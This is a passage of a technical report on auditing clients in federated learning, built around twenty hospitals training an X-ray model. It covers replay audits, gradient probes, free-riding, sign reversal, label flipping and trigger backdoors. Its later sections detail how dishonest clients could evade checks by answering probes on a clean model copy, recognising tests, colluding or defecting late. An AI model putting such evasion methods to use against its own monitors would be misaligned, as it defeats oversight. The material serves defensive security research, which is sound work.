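A single failure is therefore a reason to look more closely, and the server should reserve its harshest penalties for failures that it can't explain in any other way. A reasonable response has five stages:

1. Retest in a way that could reveal an innocent cause. After a failed replay, the committee can recompute the same committed step on different hardware. After a failed gradient probe, the server can send a fresh batch and have the hospital compute the answer on another machine, or with software that gives identical results on every chip.
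2. Withhold the hospital's update until the result is clear. Leaving out one of twenty updates for a round does little harm, although the shared model may miss the children's hospital if this goes on for weeks.
3. Investigate. The server can compare software versions, run the probe on the same type of machine and test the hospital in every round for a while. It should also look at who else failed. If five hospitals fail just after a software update, the update or the server's own reference answer is the likelier culprit.
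4. Exclude the hospital and take its deposit if the failures continue after the server has ruled out technical causes, or if a replay shows a difference far too large for rounding to explain.
5. Allow an appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.

A dishonest hospital that knows it is under suspicion can behave honestly until the server stops retesting it, so passing a retest with a new task doesn't clear it. Recomputing the same committed step is much better evidence, because the hospital can no longer change what it submitted.

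Secure aggregation can also make it awkward to withhold an update. In the simple version with paired masks, removing one hospital's update leaves the masks it shared with the other nineteen uncancelled, which makes the sum useless. The federation has to either use a protocol that can handle missing clients or finish the test before the hospitals mask their updates.

A meaningful appeal requires the server to keep the model version, the batch, the response, the tolerance and the software versions from the failed test. An independent expert can then repeat a probe on the server's data without seeing any patient records. For a replay on private X-rays, a second committee could repeat the calculation inside MPC, provided the hospital has kept the batch.

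The server shouldn't hold the deposits, since it could profit by failing honest hospitals. *Payments for Outsourced Computations* addresses a similar conflict between a worker who may not do the job and an employer who may not pay. It has a neutral bank issue payment tokens, which the employer hides in the job so that the worker can recover one only by finishing the work. The hospitals could likewise leave their deposits with a bank and instruct it to pay out only after the time for an appeal has passed.

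## Which kinds of poisoning the tests catch and miss

Audit rates and deposits deter only cheating that a test can detect. A dishonest client can tamper with its data, the model it trains, or the update after training, and each check detects only some of this tampering.

The table shows how the three kinds of check perform against nine kinds of misbehaviour. The word in brackets shows whether each entry is based on a published experiment ("measured") or on how the check works ("design"). The entries in the replay column apply when the committee audits the step in question. Those in the backdoor row apply when the client poisoned its images before it enrolled.

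| Attack | Device and data questions | Task on server data | Replay audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle free-riding | Misses (design) | Misses (design) | Catches (design) |
| Reuse of an old gradient | Misses (design) | Misses (design) | Catches (measured) |
| Random updates | Misses (design) | Misses (design) | Catches (design) |
| Sign reversal or scaling | Misses (design) | Misses (design) | Catches (measured) |
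| Labels flipped before enrolment | Misses (design) | Misses (design) | Misses (design) |
| Labels flipped later | Unknown | Misses (design) | Catches (measured) |
| Backdoor learned from poisoned data | Misses (design) | Misses (design) | Misses (design) |
| Small crafted change to the update | Misses (design) | Misses (design) | Catches if harmful in one step (measured), otherwise unknown |
| Alteration of the local model | Misses (design) | Catches if the client answers on the altered model, misses if it answers on a clean copy (both measured) | Catches only if the client's update comes from the altered model (design) |

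Device and data questions have an unknown result for labels flipped later because Moyeen and colleagues didn't test their questions separately from their filter.

Su and colleagues also tested small crafted changes to part of a gradient, letting the attacker alter only the 1% or 10% of numbers in LeNet's gradient that most affected the loss. Without a check, these attacks succeeded in 43% and 56.5% of cases, respectively. None succeeded against OPFL, even though in the 10% test the researchers switched off the limits above the 90th percentile and kept only the one on the largest difference. They caution that this doesn't establish security for every choice of percentiles or of numbers to attack.

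### A hospital that skips its training

Suppose each of the twenty hospitals takes one training step per round, as OPFL assumes. The dishonest hospital takes none and reports a gradient of zero.

A hospital that skips the training still has the same computer and stored files, so its answers to questions about them stay the same. It also has the current model, w_t, and the server's 16 images, so it can do the task on the server's data.

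The replay audit compares the reported gradient with the one the committee recomputes from the hospital's own X-rays. If the committee gets M for one of the numbers and the hospital reported zero, the absolute difference is |M| and the relative difference is

|M| / (|M| + ε)

This is close to 100% unless M is about as small as ε. Nearly every number in the gradient is therefore off by about its full value, while an honest gradient typically differs very little from its replay.

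### How little a fake update need differ from an honest one

A server that can see individual updates can spot an all-zero update without a replay, so published free-rider attacks are designed to make the fake update look ordinary.

Fraboni and colleagues have the free-rider return the model it received with a little random noise added. The free-rider has no data for estimating how large the noise should be, so it measures how much the shared model changed in the first round and matches that. It then shrinks the noise over time, since honest updates usually shrink too. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the loss, that training still ends, on average, at the model the honest clients would have reached alone. The final model varies more from run to run, and the variation grows with the amount of data the free-rider claims to have.

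One set of experiments added free-riders to five honest clients training on handwritten digits, photographs or the text of Shakespeare's plays. In the Shakespeare experiment, the model's accuracy with one free-rider stayed within the range of 30 training runs without any. Even with 45 free-riders, the final accuracy was similar, although the loss fell so slowly that training didn't converge in a reasonable time. Good accuracy in the shared model is therefore weak evidence that every client trained.

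A free-rider can get closer still by copying the others. In the "delta weights" attack that Lin and colleagues describe, it subtracts the previous shared model from the current one and sends the result:

u = w_t − w_(t−1)

A free-rider can send the shared model's change over the previous round as its own update. Because the server averages the updates it receives, this change equals the average of that round's twenty updates. Suppose the hospitals' updates to one parameter ranged from 0.004 to 0.020 and averaged 0.012, raising the parameter from 0.300 to 0.312. The free-rider sends 0.012, which is more typical than most of the genuine updates.

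The copy hardly slows the training either. If *h* is the average of the nineteen honest updates in the current round, the shared model moves by

0.95h + 0.05(w_t − w_(t−1))

This is the formula for momentum, in which each step includes 5% of the previous one. As long as the honest updates change slowly from round to round, the model moves almost as far as it would with twenty honest hospitals. A hospital that sent zeros would make each step 5% smaller.

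Two free-riders using this method would send identical updates, which would give them away. A copy can also stand out because its numbers are less spread out than those in a genuine update. This happened to the averaged update in Lin and colleagues' tests when each honest client had only one or two of the ten digits. Adding a little random noise deals with both problems. In a test with one free-rider among 100 clients, an existing anomaly detector could no longer tell the fake update from the honest ones once noise was added. A detector that also measured the spread of the numbers still caught it, but when 20 of the 100 clients were free-riders, no threshold cleanly separated them from the rest. All of these tests used handwritten digits and a small network, so the disguise might be easier or harder with larger models.

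Looking typical doesn't help a fake update pass a replay, because the committee compares it with the gradient that this hospital's X-rays produce on this round's model, not with other hospitals' updates. A client that submits last round's average fails, even though that average may resemble an honest update very closely. So does a client that reuses its own old gradients.

### A hospital that reverses its finished update

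Now suppose the hospital trains correctly, obtains the update *u*, and sends −*u*. If the twenty honest updates would have been about equal, the shared model moves 18/20 as far as it should. If the hospital sends −19*u* instead, it cancels the other nineteen updates and the model doesn't move.

Its device and its files are unchanged, so it can answer every question about them truthfully. Its response to the task on the server's data is

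hash(∇L(w_t; B))

where *L* is the loss, ∇ stands for its gradient with respect to the parameters, and *B* is the server's batch. The update *u* does not appear in this expression. The hospital could compute the answer before it started training, and reversing the update afterwards would not alter a single block of the response.

The next round's test doesn't detect the damage either. By then the reversed update has changed the shared model, but the server computes its reference answer on that same model, so its answer still matches the hospital's. A hospital could reverse its update in every round of training and pass this test every time.

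A replay does reveal the reversal. The committee gets M where the hospital submitted −M, so the absolute difference is 2|M| and the relative difference is about 200%. Scaled gradients also fail. A gradient multiplied by five differs from its replay by 80% in relative terms, and one multiplied by ten differs by 90%. These differences are all well above the 3% limit on the median relative difference in the earlier example with five numbers.

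### A hospital with false labels from the start

The earlier one-parameter model, whose gradient is (*wx* − *y*)*x*, shows how a replay misses false labels. Let *x* = 1 stand for an X-ray that shows pneumonia, with 1 as the correct label and 0 as the label for healthy lungs. Suppose *w* is currently 0.4.

With the correct label, the gradient is (0.4 − 1) × 1 = −0.6. Training moves against the gradient, so *w* rises and the model gets better at recognising the disease. If the hospital labelled the image 0 before enrolling, the gradient is 0.4 and training lowers *w*. The mislabelled image undoes two thirds of the effect of a correctly labelled copy at another hospital.

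The committee also uses the label 0 and gets 0.4, so the difference is zero. If the hospital had changed the label after committing, the committee would have got −0.6.

The false label doesn't affect the other two checks either, because the stored fingerprint already matches the mislabelled file and the server's task doesn't use the hospital's images.

### A hospital that trains on images with a trigger

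In the last case, the hospital picks 200 of its 2,000 X-rays, all showing pneumonia, paints a small white square in the corner of each and labels them healthy. It then enrols and trains exactly as instructed. A batch of 50 contains five of these images on average. The gradient of such a batch is

G = 0.9 G_clean + 0.1 G_trigger

where G_clean is the average gradient of the 45 ordinary images and G_trigger that of the five altered ones. The second term teaches the model the backdoor. The committee replays the whole batch, so its result contains the same second term, and the difference is again no more than rounding.

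The task on the server's data would miss this backdoor even if the server guessed the trigger and painted the same square on its own 16 images. The hospital and the server would both compute the gradient on the same shared model, including any backdoor it had already learned, so their answers would match. To find the backdoor, the server would have to check the model's predictions on those images.

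The hospital could also put the square only on X-rays of healthy lungs. Every label would then be correct, but the model might still learn to treat the square as a sign of health.

These last two hospitals pass for the same reason. If *F* is the prescribed training procedure and *D* is the data to which the client committed, a replay tests whether

u = F(w_t, D)

Both hospitals satisfy this equation because they corrupted *D* and the committee computes its own result from the same *D*. They would still pass if the committee audited every step with no tolerance, or required a flawless cryptographic proof that the client did the training.

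Replay still limits what such a hospital can do. The hospital can send only the update that its committed data produce, and it had to choose those data before training began. Without replay, it could make up an update tailored to whatever the other nineteen hospitals are sending that round.

### Faults that look like attacks

A failed replay shows that the hospital didn't submit the gradient its data should have produced. Ordinary mistakes can produce the same numbers as an attack, so the failure doesn't reveal the cause.

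In Lin and colleagues' version of federated learning, each client sends a gradient that the server subtracts, whereas the hospitals here send a change in the parameters that the server adds. If an honest hospital installed software written for the other convention, its updates would have the wrong sign and look the same as deliberately reversed ones. If its training program crashed and returned the parameters it had received, the hospital would look like an idle free-rider.

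A failed download could leave a hospital with last round's model. Its answer to the server's task would then probably be wrong in most blocks, just as if it had altered the current model. The server can check for this by computing the answer for the previous model. If the hospital's hashes match that answer, a failed download is the likely cause.

The checks do not detect mistakes in the data. If a faulty export at an honest hospital swapped the labels for pneumonia and healthy lungs before enrolment, the hospital would pass all three checks and do the same damage as one that swapped them deliberately.

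Differences in software are easier to recognise, because they tend to leave a steady pattern. Kuehne-Schlinkert measured how much the gradient hashes of honest machines disagreed:

- 0.42% of blocks between two machines with the same type of processor and the same operating system
- 2.08% when only the operating system differed
- 2.50% when only the type of processor differed
- 3.21% when both differed

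Two machines of the same type on different continents returned identical gradients. The mismatch therefore depends on the combination of processor, operating system and software library, and hardly at all on the individual computer. Changing the library version can also remove the mismatch, as it did for two of the test machines, which then agreed exactly. An honest hospital's mismatch may therefore jump when it installs an update. A small, constant mismatch that began with an update probably comes from the software.

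Large mismatches are more ambiguous, because an honest answer computed on a GPU can differ from the server's as much as an attacker's does. Kuehne-Schlinkert requires clients to answer on a CPU, so the audit treats a client that attributes a mismatch to its GPU as having tampered with the model. A hospital whose technician selected the GPU by mistake would therefore be classed as an attacker.

Kuehne-Schlinkert's audit also classifies the clients it catches by motive, but it can get the motive wrong. It labels a client that is repeatedly slow as a spy, meaning one looking for other people's data, and a client with wrong hashes but normal timing as a saboteur. It caught 16 spies that were using the generative attack and labelled 15 of them as saboteurs.

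### Honest hospitals with unusual patients

The children's hospital should pass both the task on the server's data and a well-calibrated replay, whereas a filter that removes outliers might reject it for having unusual patients. However, a hospital with false labels also passes both tests, so they cannot distinguish it from the children's hospital.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, describe a test meant to separate unusual clients from malicious ones. They reason that an honest client, however unusual, keeps pulling the model towards its own data. An attacker that calculates its update to oppose everyone else's will change direction much more. The test works as follows:

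1. The server takes the client's latest update, shrinks it to length 1 and adds noise to the first tenth of its numbers. The altered update points about 18 degrees away from the original.
2. The server sends this to the client as if it were the combined update from all clients. The shared model makes no progress in that round.
3. The client applies it, trains as usual and returns a new update.
4. The server computes *S*, the cosine similarity between what it sent and what came back, and *L*, the length of the response. The client's "abnormality" is −S/L if S is zero or more, and −S × L if S is negative.
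5. The server multiplies the abnormality by 0.1 and subtracts the result from the client's trust score, which starts at 1. At zero, the server excludes the client. The score can rise only after a run of good results, for instance ten in a row.

Suppose the children's hospital returns an update of length 2 with a similarity of 0.8. Its abnormality is −0.4, so it loses no trust. An attacker that returns an update of the same length with a similarity of −0.5 has an abnormality of 1. Its trust drops to 0.9, and ten such results would exclude it.

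Yan and colleagues tested RECESS on handwritten characters from 3,400 people, a dataset in which clients naturally differ. Without an attack, the model reached 82.3% accuracy with RECESS, about the same as with plain averaging, but only 68.6% with Krum. Accuracy also exceeded 82% with the trimmed mean and with FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server trains on a small clean dataset. The result therefore doesn't show that RECESS keeps unusual clients that these two methods lose.

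When 20% of clients were malicious and knew both the aggregation rule and the honest updates, accuracy was 81.5% with RECESS, 76.2% with FLTrust and 61.3% with the trimmed mean.

These attackers calculated their updates from those of the honest clients, and the proof that accompanies RECESS assumes that they do so. A hospital with false labels pulls the model steadily towards its own mislabelled X-rays without needing to react to other clients, so by the test's logic it should look about as consistent as the children's hospital. Yan and colleagues also leave out an existing attack in which fake clients always pull the model towards one fixed, inaccurate model, partly because they consider it unrealistic to add so many fake clients.

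RECESS isn't designed to catch free-riders, and the copying attack would do very well against it. A free-rider that sends back the combined update it just received is returning the server's own test, so the similarity is exactly 1.

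## How dishonest clients may learn to pass

Most of the attackers in these experiments behave the same way whether or not the server is testing them. A real attacker may know how the check works, recognize a test and change its behavior in response. Several published checks depend on an assumption about clients that a dishonest client could easily violate.

### Answering on a clean copy

The gradient audit relies on a client answering the probe on the same model it uses for everything else. When Kuehne-Schlinkert's attackers answered the probe on an untouched copy of the model and altered a second copy, detection fell from 48 of 48 to 0 of 48.

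Changing the tolerance can't fix this, because these attackers' answers were bit-for-bit identical to honest ones and so had zero mismatch. An honest hospital on different hardware can have a small mismatch, so a stricter tolerance could reject that hospital while still accepting every attacker. A larger batch or a finer rounding grid wouldn't help either, because the correct answer depends only on w_t and the batch, and the client has both.

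Kuehne-Schlinkert argues that the audit at least makes attacks less convenient, since standard extraction tools run inside the training loop and an attacker would have to adapt them. But evading the audit requires only one extra copy of the model, so this protection may not last long.

The remedy is to tie the tested computation to the update. Kuehne-Schlinkert suggests using protected hardware that certifies the training, or a cryptographic proof that the client trained as prescribed, and says that either would close the gap. Either would stop a client from submitting an update computed on the altered copy, but a proof of training covers only the computation that produced the update. A hospital could therefore train honestly, prove it, and then analyse another copy of the model. Protected hardware could prevent that only if it also kept the model hidden from the hospital.

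This limit matters less for poisoning, because a poisoner must put its changes in the update, and a replay audit like OPFL's checks the update itself.

### Forging an answer from an altered model

An attacker without a clean copy would have to alter its model without changing the gradient on the server's batch. Kuehne-Schlinkert tested this with an attacker that knew both the model and the batch. The attacker tried to make the altered model useful for extracting data while keeping the gradient close to the correct one, and Kuehne-Schlinkert varied how much weight it gave to each aim.

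With no attempt at concealment, the attack changed 82% of the rounded numbers in the gradient. When the attack was weakened to 4.8% of its original benefit, it changed 78%, and at 1.9% it changed 74%. None of these versions came close to passing the check. Only the unaltered model passed, and it gave the attacker no benefit.

Forgery is hard here, probably because the gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, and the attacker has to match nearly all of them. If the server asked only for the model's loss on the batch, which is a single number, many altered models could give the right answer. A defender should therefore prefer probes whose answers contain many numbers.

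The experiment used one kind of attack on a small network, so a better method of forgery might exist, though a client that can keep a clean copy does not need one.

### Recognising a test

Some checks work only if clients don't know when they are happening. Suppose the server tests a hospital in 10% of rounds, and the hospital recognises 90% of the tests. It trains honestly whenever it recognises one and cheats in all other rounds. The chance that a test exposes it in a given round is

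0.10 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.01

or 1%. The server then needs 299 rounds for a 95% chance of catching the hospital, instead of 29. The deposit has to exceed 90 times the gain from one round of cheating, instead of nine times.

This assumes that the hospital never mistakes an ordinary round for a test. If it mistook half of them, it would cheat about half as often, and a deposit of 45 times the gain would be enough. The server therefore benefits from making ordinary rounds look like tests, as well as making tests look like ordinary rounds.

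A client could recognise a probe in several ways:

- By its data. The images may come from a public collection or an unfamiliar type of scanner, or the client may have seen them before.
- By its timing. The request may always arrive at the same point in a round, or every tenth round.
- By its format. The batch may contain 16 images when ordinary batches contain 50, or the request may use its own type of message or require a CPU.

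The gradient audit is easy to recognise in all these ways, but it doesn't rely on secrecy because it tests every client in every round. RECESS, the test by Yan and colleagues, needs secrecy because it sends each client an altered copy of the client's own last update as if it were the combined one. A hospital might notice this, since a genuine average of updates from twenty different hospitals would rarely be so close to its own. Two hospitals that compared their "combined" updates from the same round would also find that they differed.

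Organisers of volunteer computing projects faced this problem much earlier. In *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, Szajda, Lawson and Owen extend ringers, the planted answers described above, to other kinds of task. Their method requires that participants can't tell planted values from ordinary ones, however many tasks they complete, and don't know how many values are planted.

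When volunteers search for short routes between cities, the organiser can check their work by planting routes it already knows. This check can easily fail if the instructions list the exact lengths of the planted routes, because a volunteer can return those routes and skip the rest of the search. If the instructions ask for every route below a certain length, the planted routes blend in with the other good ones, although the organiser may receive more results than it needs.

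Reusing a small stock of tests is another weakness. Companies that pay people online to label data often mix in "gold questions" whose answers they already know. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that lets workers pool fingerprints of the questions they see. The few gold questions go to many workers, so they turn up more often than the others. The fingerprints also match nearly identical questions, so generating variations on one template offers little protection.

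*Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* describes the same kind of plug-in and reports that the most common countermeasures are ineffective in practice. But recognising tests doesn't always lead to cheating. In an experiment by Checco and colleagues, workers with the plug-in spent more time on the questions it flagged but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose.

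A server that hides probes among other tasks could have the same problem. If it draws 16 images per round from a stock of 200, each image will have appeared four times on average after 50 rounds. It would need 16,000 images to avoid repeats over 1,000 rounds. The gradient audit can reuse images more safely because the model changes every round, so old answers are no longer correct.

A defender can measure how recognisable the probes are by training a classifier to tell them from ordinary tasks, using everything a client would see, including arrival times. The share of probes the classifier identifies can replace the 90% in the calculation above. A determined client may identify more probes than the classifier does, so this share is a minimum.

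### Sharing answers

The gradient audit sends every client the same batch and model, so each round has one correct answer. Colluding clients can't change that answer, but one of them can compute it and share it with the others. The server then can't tell from a correct response which client did the calculation.

The server could prevent simple copying by sending each client a different batch. Kuehne-Schlinkert measured 32 milliseconds per answer, so twenty individual answers would take about 0.64 seconds, or three quarters of an ordinary round, and fifty would take about 1.6 seconds. This may be acceptable if the server does the work while the clients are training. Or it could pick two of the twenty hospitals at random each round and send individual batches only to them, which would take about 64 milliseconds.

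Probing individual batches still doesn't show which client did the work, because anyone with w_t and the batch can answer a probe. One hospital could easily compute the answers for all its partners.

A stronger remedy is to ask about a computation on the client's own committed data, as a replay audit does. Even then, two colluding hospitals could commit to the same X-rays, train once and submit the result twice. The commitments Su and colleagues describe wouldn't reveal this, because each client mixes its own secret random numbers into the hashes. The committee could compare the hospitals' gradients inside MPC to look for near-duplicates, but OPFL doesn't include this step.

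Giving several clients the same task and comparing their answers does not reliably stop dishonest clients from passing, because they can collude. In *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations*, Szajda, Lawson and Owen call this vulnerability a significant disadvantage of the approach.

### Honest at first, dishonest later

A server that adds up evidence over many rounds relies on a client's behaviour staying much the same. A client could exploit this in FedChallenger by building up a high trust score before it starts to cheat.

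Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, measured the effect on WEF-defense, an existing defence against free-riders. Each client reports how many of its training steps changed each weight in the network's second-to-last layer by more than the average amount. The server adds up these counts over all rounds and looks for clients with unusual totals.

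In the test, all clients trained honestly for two rounds, and then 30% of them began sending fake updates. On handwritten digits, with similar data at every client, the defence's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was between 0.20 and 0.41 for the four attacks. Many of these free-riders remained undetected until the last round.

Looking at each round separately helped in many cases. The score rose from 0.20 to 0.93 for free-riders that copied the shared model's last change and added noise. But it stayed at 0.20 for those that added no noise, and it fell from 0.99 to zero for random updates in one test on photographs. The honest start therefore can't be the whole explanation. By the end of the 50 rounds on handwritten digits, the two honest rounds made up only 4% of the record, and the copied updates looked honest enough without them.

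Nakamura's own method, S2-WEF, also scores each round separately. From the models it has sent out, the server can work out what counts a client would report if the client copied the last change. It looks for clients whose reports resemble those counts and compares the clients with one another. In the main tests, one client in ten began free-riding in the third round. The mean F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and attack, and 0.86 in the other.

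When no client was cheating, the method's false alarm rate rose to 8.8% on a dataset of personal incomes and 9.7% on photographs. If the false alarms on photographs occurred at random, an honest client would have an 87% chance of being flagged at least once in 20 rounds. Nakamura's server only leaves out a flagged client's update for that round, and the shared model's accuracy hardly changed. A federation that expelled clients or took their deposits after one failure couldn't use the method safely.

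The counts also come from the client, which can invent them. Nakamura leaves open how to stop a client that behaves honestly for a while, learns what honest counts look like, and then fabricates them. One suggestion is to choose the layer at random, so that the client would have to be ready to fake many different patterns. In a large network, faking them might take more work than honest training, but Nakamura doesn't test this.

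### Learning from the server's decisions

A client can learn something about the test each time the server accepts or excludes it. Someone who controls several clients could have them deviate by different amounts and see which ones the server accepts. Ten yes-or-no answers could in principle narrow an unknown limit to about a thousandth of its original range.

Exclusion makes it harder for dishonest clients to learn to pass the checks only if they stay excluded. *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2025) highlights malicious clients that reconnect after the server removes them, and proposes identity checks as the remedy.

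If the server publishes its tolerance, it should make it strict enough that any update that passes can do little harm. It can still tell clients only whether they passed, and release the exact mismatch on appeal.

Knowledge of the defence has already helped attackers evade filters that examine updates. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), a coordinator simulates the server's defence and adjusts the malicious clients' updates to get past it. In one test, this cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.6% to 9.2%.

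No published experiment appears to have trained an attacker against repeated probes in federated learning and then measured whether it could pass new ones. Experiments directly support clean-copy evasion and delayed defection, but the best evidence on recognising tests comes from crowdworkers. The way the checks work also makes it possible for clients to share answers and learn from the server's decisions, but how much this would help a real attacker is still conjecture.

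### How to test a new scheme

A defender should build attackers specifically to defeat the scheme under test, and run them in a simulated federation before relying on it. A reasonable protocol has seven parts:

1. Give the attacker the full design, including the tolerance and the audit rate. Withhold only what a real server could keep secret, such as the seed for the next batch. *SLVR* (2025), which uses clients' data to check updates, offers a good model. Its adversary knows the aggregation and checking algorithms, and can set a check's score to any value if a malicious client supplied the data for it.
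2. Let the attacker keep separate copies of the model and of its data, one for answering and one for cheating. Run each attack with and without them.
3. Change the attacker's behaviour over time. It might cheat from the start, after two rounds, halfway through or only now and then, and stop whenever it suspects a test. Use the audit rate planned for the real federation, which the adaptive test of OPFL did not do.
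4. Let malicious clients share probes, answers and the server's decisions. Increase their number until the scheme fails, even if that takes more than half of all clients.
5. Let the attacker learn. Allow it a fixed number of rounds and of replacement identities, then test it on new probes and compare it with an attacker that had no practice.
6. Run the scheme with no attackers at all, on varied hardware and with some unusual but honest clients. The high false alarm rates for S2-WEF appeared in exactly this kind of test.
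7. Report damage and detection together for every strength of attack. Damage could be lost accuracy, the success rate of a backdoor or the computing time a free-rider saved. Detection should include how many rounds the attacker lasted.

The last point can change which scheme looks better. Suppose one scheme catches 95% of attackers, but typically only after 40 rounds, when their backdoor already works on 90% of triggered X-rays. Another catches only 20%, but the attackers it misses have to keep their changes so small that the backdoor works on 1% of triggered X-rays. The first scheme would rank higher on detection rate, although the second protects patients far better.

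## Checking the submitted update itself

A client can evade a probe by answering it with a clean copy of the model, because the answer and the client update are separate messages. To prevent this, the server has to check something that depends on the update. It can require attestation from protected hardware of how the client produced the update, require a proof about the update's contents, open part of the update, or run the updated model on the server's own inputs.

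### Signed records from protected hardware

In remote attestation, a device proves to someone elsewhere which software it is running. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, extend this to the training itself. Their system, Sentinel, relies on a trusted execution environment, the protected part of the client's processor. It works as follows:

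1. Before training begins, the operator of the federation adds reporting instructions to the training program.
2. In each round, the server sends every client the current model and a fresh challenge.
3. While the client trains, a recorder in the protected environment logs which parts of the program run and in what order. It also logs how the program uses the dataset, learning rate, weights, gradients and loss.
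4. The protected hardware hashes the log, the update and the challenge together and signs the result with its own key.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the log with the path an honest run would take. The dataset and learning rate must stay the same throughout, and only the optimiser may change the weights. If anything doesn't match, the server leaves the update out.

The signature covers the update, so a hospital that trains correctly and then sends −*u* instead of *u* fails the check. Doing an honest run on a clean copy doesn't help either, because the signed record of that run matches only the update it produced. The challenge prevents a client from resending last week's update with last week's record.

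Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients that trained on photographs or pictures of clothing for 30 rounds. Attackers tried to plant a backdoor, either by diverting the program to a malicious optimiser or by overwriting the finished update. With Sentinel, the backdoor never worked in any of the eight combinations of attack, dataset and data distribution. It worked on 8.4% to 70.5% of triggered inputs with plain averaging, and on at least 97.8% with Krum.

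These attacks break exactly the rules that the recorder enforces, so the zeros mostly show what happens once the server has excluded every attacker. The paper gives no false alarm rate for honest devices. Its results also don't fully support its claim that Sentinel had the highest accuracy against attackers that only wanted to damage the model. For instance, on photographs spread evenly among clients, the coordinate-by-coordinate median reached 68.5% accuracy against one such attack, while Sentinel reached 67.2%.

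Recording adds modest overhead. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, it slowed training by 8.7% to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. The largest record was about 119 kB, and the server verified it in less than 7 milliseconds. These tests did not involve a GPU, and a hospital that trains on one would need a recorder that also covers it.

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who breaks into a device's software, perhaps on a battlefield, and they exclude physical attacks. This assumption fits a hacked hospital better than a dishonest one, which has the computer on its premises and can tamper with the hardware for as long as it likes. A dishonest hospital could more easily relabel its pneumonia cases before the program loads them. The paper presents Sentinel as a defence against data poisoning, but the recorder protects the dataset only once it has been loaded, so the hardware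 would sign an accurate record of training on false labels.

### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, while a cheating prover almost always fails to prove a false one.

How useful such a proof is depends on the statement it proves. Proving that an update's length is at most 3 is far easier than proving that the update is the result of training on the client's registered data, but it rules out far less.

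*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) deals with the simpler kind of statement. The server publishes a rule that every update must satisfy, and each client proves that its hidden update does. The proof needs several verifiers, at least some of them honest, so the clients verify one another's updates under the server's supervision.

The system uses Shamir's secret sharing to keep the updates private. Suppose a hospital wants to share the number 7. It draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each of the others one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15), (3, 19) and so on. A single point reveals nothing about the number, because a line through it could cross the axis at any value. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7. Using a curve instead of a line raises the number of points needed to recover the number.

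A round has four steps:

1. Each client computes its update and a proof that the update obeys the rule.
2. It splits both into shares and sends one share of each to every other client. If the system has to withstand *m* dishonest clients, it takes *m* + 1 shares to recover anything.
3. The other clients check the proof on their shares. As in MPC, only the multiplications are difficult, so the proof supplies extra values for them, which the verifiers test at a random point.
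4. The clients add up their shares of the updates that passed, and the server recovers only the total.

A false proof passes with probability at most (2M − 2)/|F|, where *M* is the number of multiplications in the rule and |F| is the size of the number system. With a million multiplications and 128-bit numbers, this bound is about 6 × 10^−33.

Some verifiers may report false shares, but the surplus points allow these to be corrected, just as one false point stands out when all the others fall on a line. By the paper's error-correction formula, a group of twenty hospitals could tolerate up to six dishonest members. A probe with a reference answer has no such limit on the number of colluding clients.

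Suppose honest updates have a length of about 2 and the server sets a limit of 3. A hospital that sends −19*u* to cancel the other hospitals' updates has an update of length 38 and can't prove that it complies. But −*u* has the same length as *u*, so it passes. Under this rule, a single hospital can move the average of twenty updates by at most 3/20, or 0.15, per round, though an attacker can push in the same direction every round.

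Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this in their definition of security. The server recovers a total that includes the updates of all honest clients and the well-formed updates of some malicious ones. Attackers can also read the rule, because it has to be public. The definition assumes that honest updates always satisfy the rule, so if the children's hospital's update fails it, the system treats that update as malformed.

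With 100 clients, 10% of them attackers, EIFFeL trained a model on handwritten digits to the same accuracy as a federation without attackers, and each round took 2.4 seconds. The timing comes from the paper's 2022 conference version, and later proof systems may be faster.

### Proving that the training took place

A proof of training would establish the stronger claim that the update is what the prescribed procedure produces from w_t and the client's committed data. It would give the server the assurance of a replay audit on every step, without needing a committee to recompute anything.

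The difficulty is how long the proofs take. Su and colleagues' comparison for OPFL implies about 12,200 seconds for proofs covering 5,000 training steps, or 2.4 seconds per step. EIFFeL needs the same time for a whole round with 100 clients, but each step here covers only one image and a network of 61,700 parameters. At that rate, a hospital would need more than 80 minutes to prove one pass over its 2,000 X-rays. The estimate rests on extrapolated proof times, and a useful X-ray classifier would be far larger than this network.

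A hospital that had committed to false labels would pass a proof of training as easily as a replay audit. A proof that the update's length is within a limit may be a bigger obstacle, because the limit restricts the update's effect no matter how the hospital produced it.

### Opening pieces that the server chooses late

A cheaper way to inspect hidden updates is to look at part of them. Karakoç, Güvenç Paltun and colleagues, in *FASIL*, a framework proposed in 2024, have the server choose that part only after it has received the updates:

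1. The client trains, divides its update into pieces, such as the layers of the network, and encrypts or masks each piece separately.
2. It sends all the hidden pieces to the server.
3. The server decides which clients to challenge and which pieces they must open.
4. Those clients send these pieces in readable form, along with the keys or masks they used.
5. The server hides the opened pieces again with the same keys and compares the result with what it received earlier. It then looks for anything abnormal in the opened values.

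As in a replay audit, the client has to commit to its whole update before it learns which parts the server will check. Suppose a network has ten layers, the dishonest hospital tampers with one of them each round, and the server opens two at random. The server has a 20% chance of opening the altered layer in any one round, and an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds.

However, the server may see the altered layer and still not recognise the alteration. A successful opening proves only that the client submitted these numbers. The server then has to judge whether they look normal, so it again faces the problem of telling an attacker from a hospital with unusual patients.

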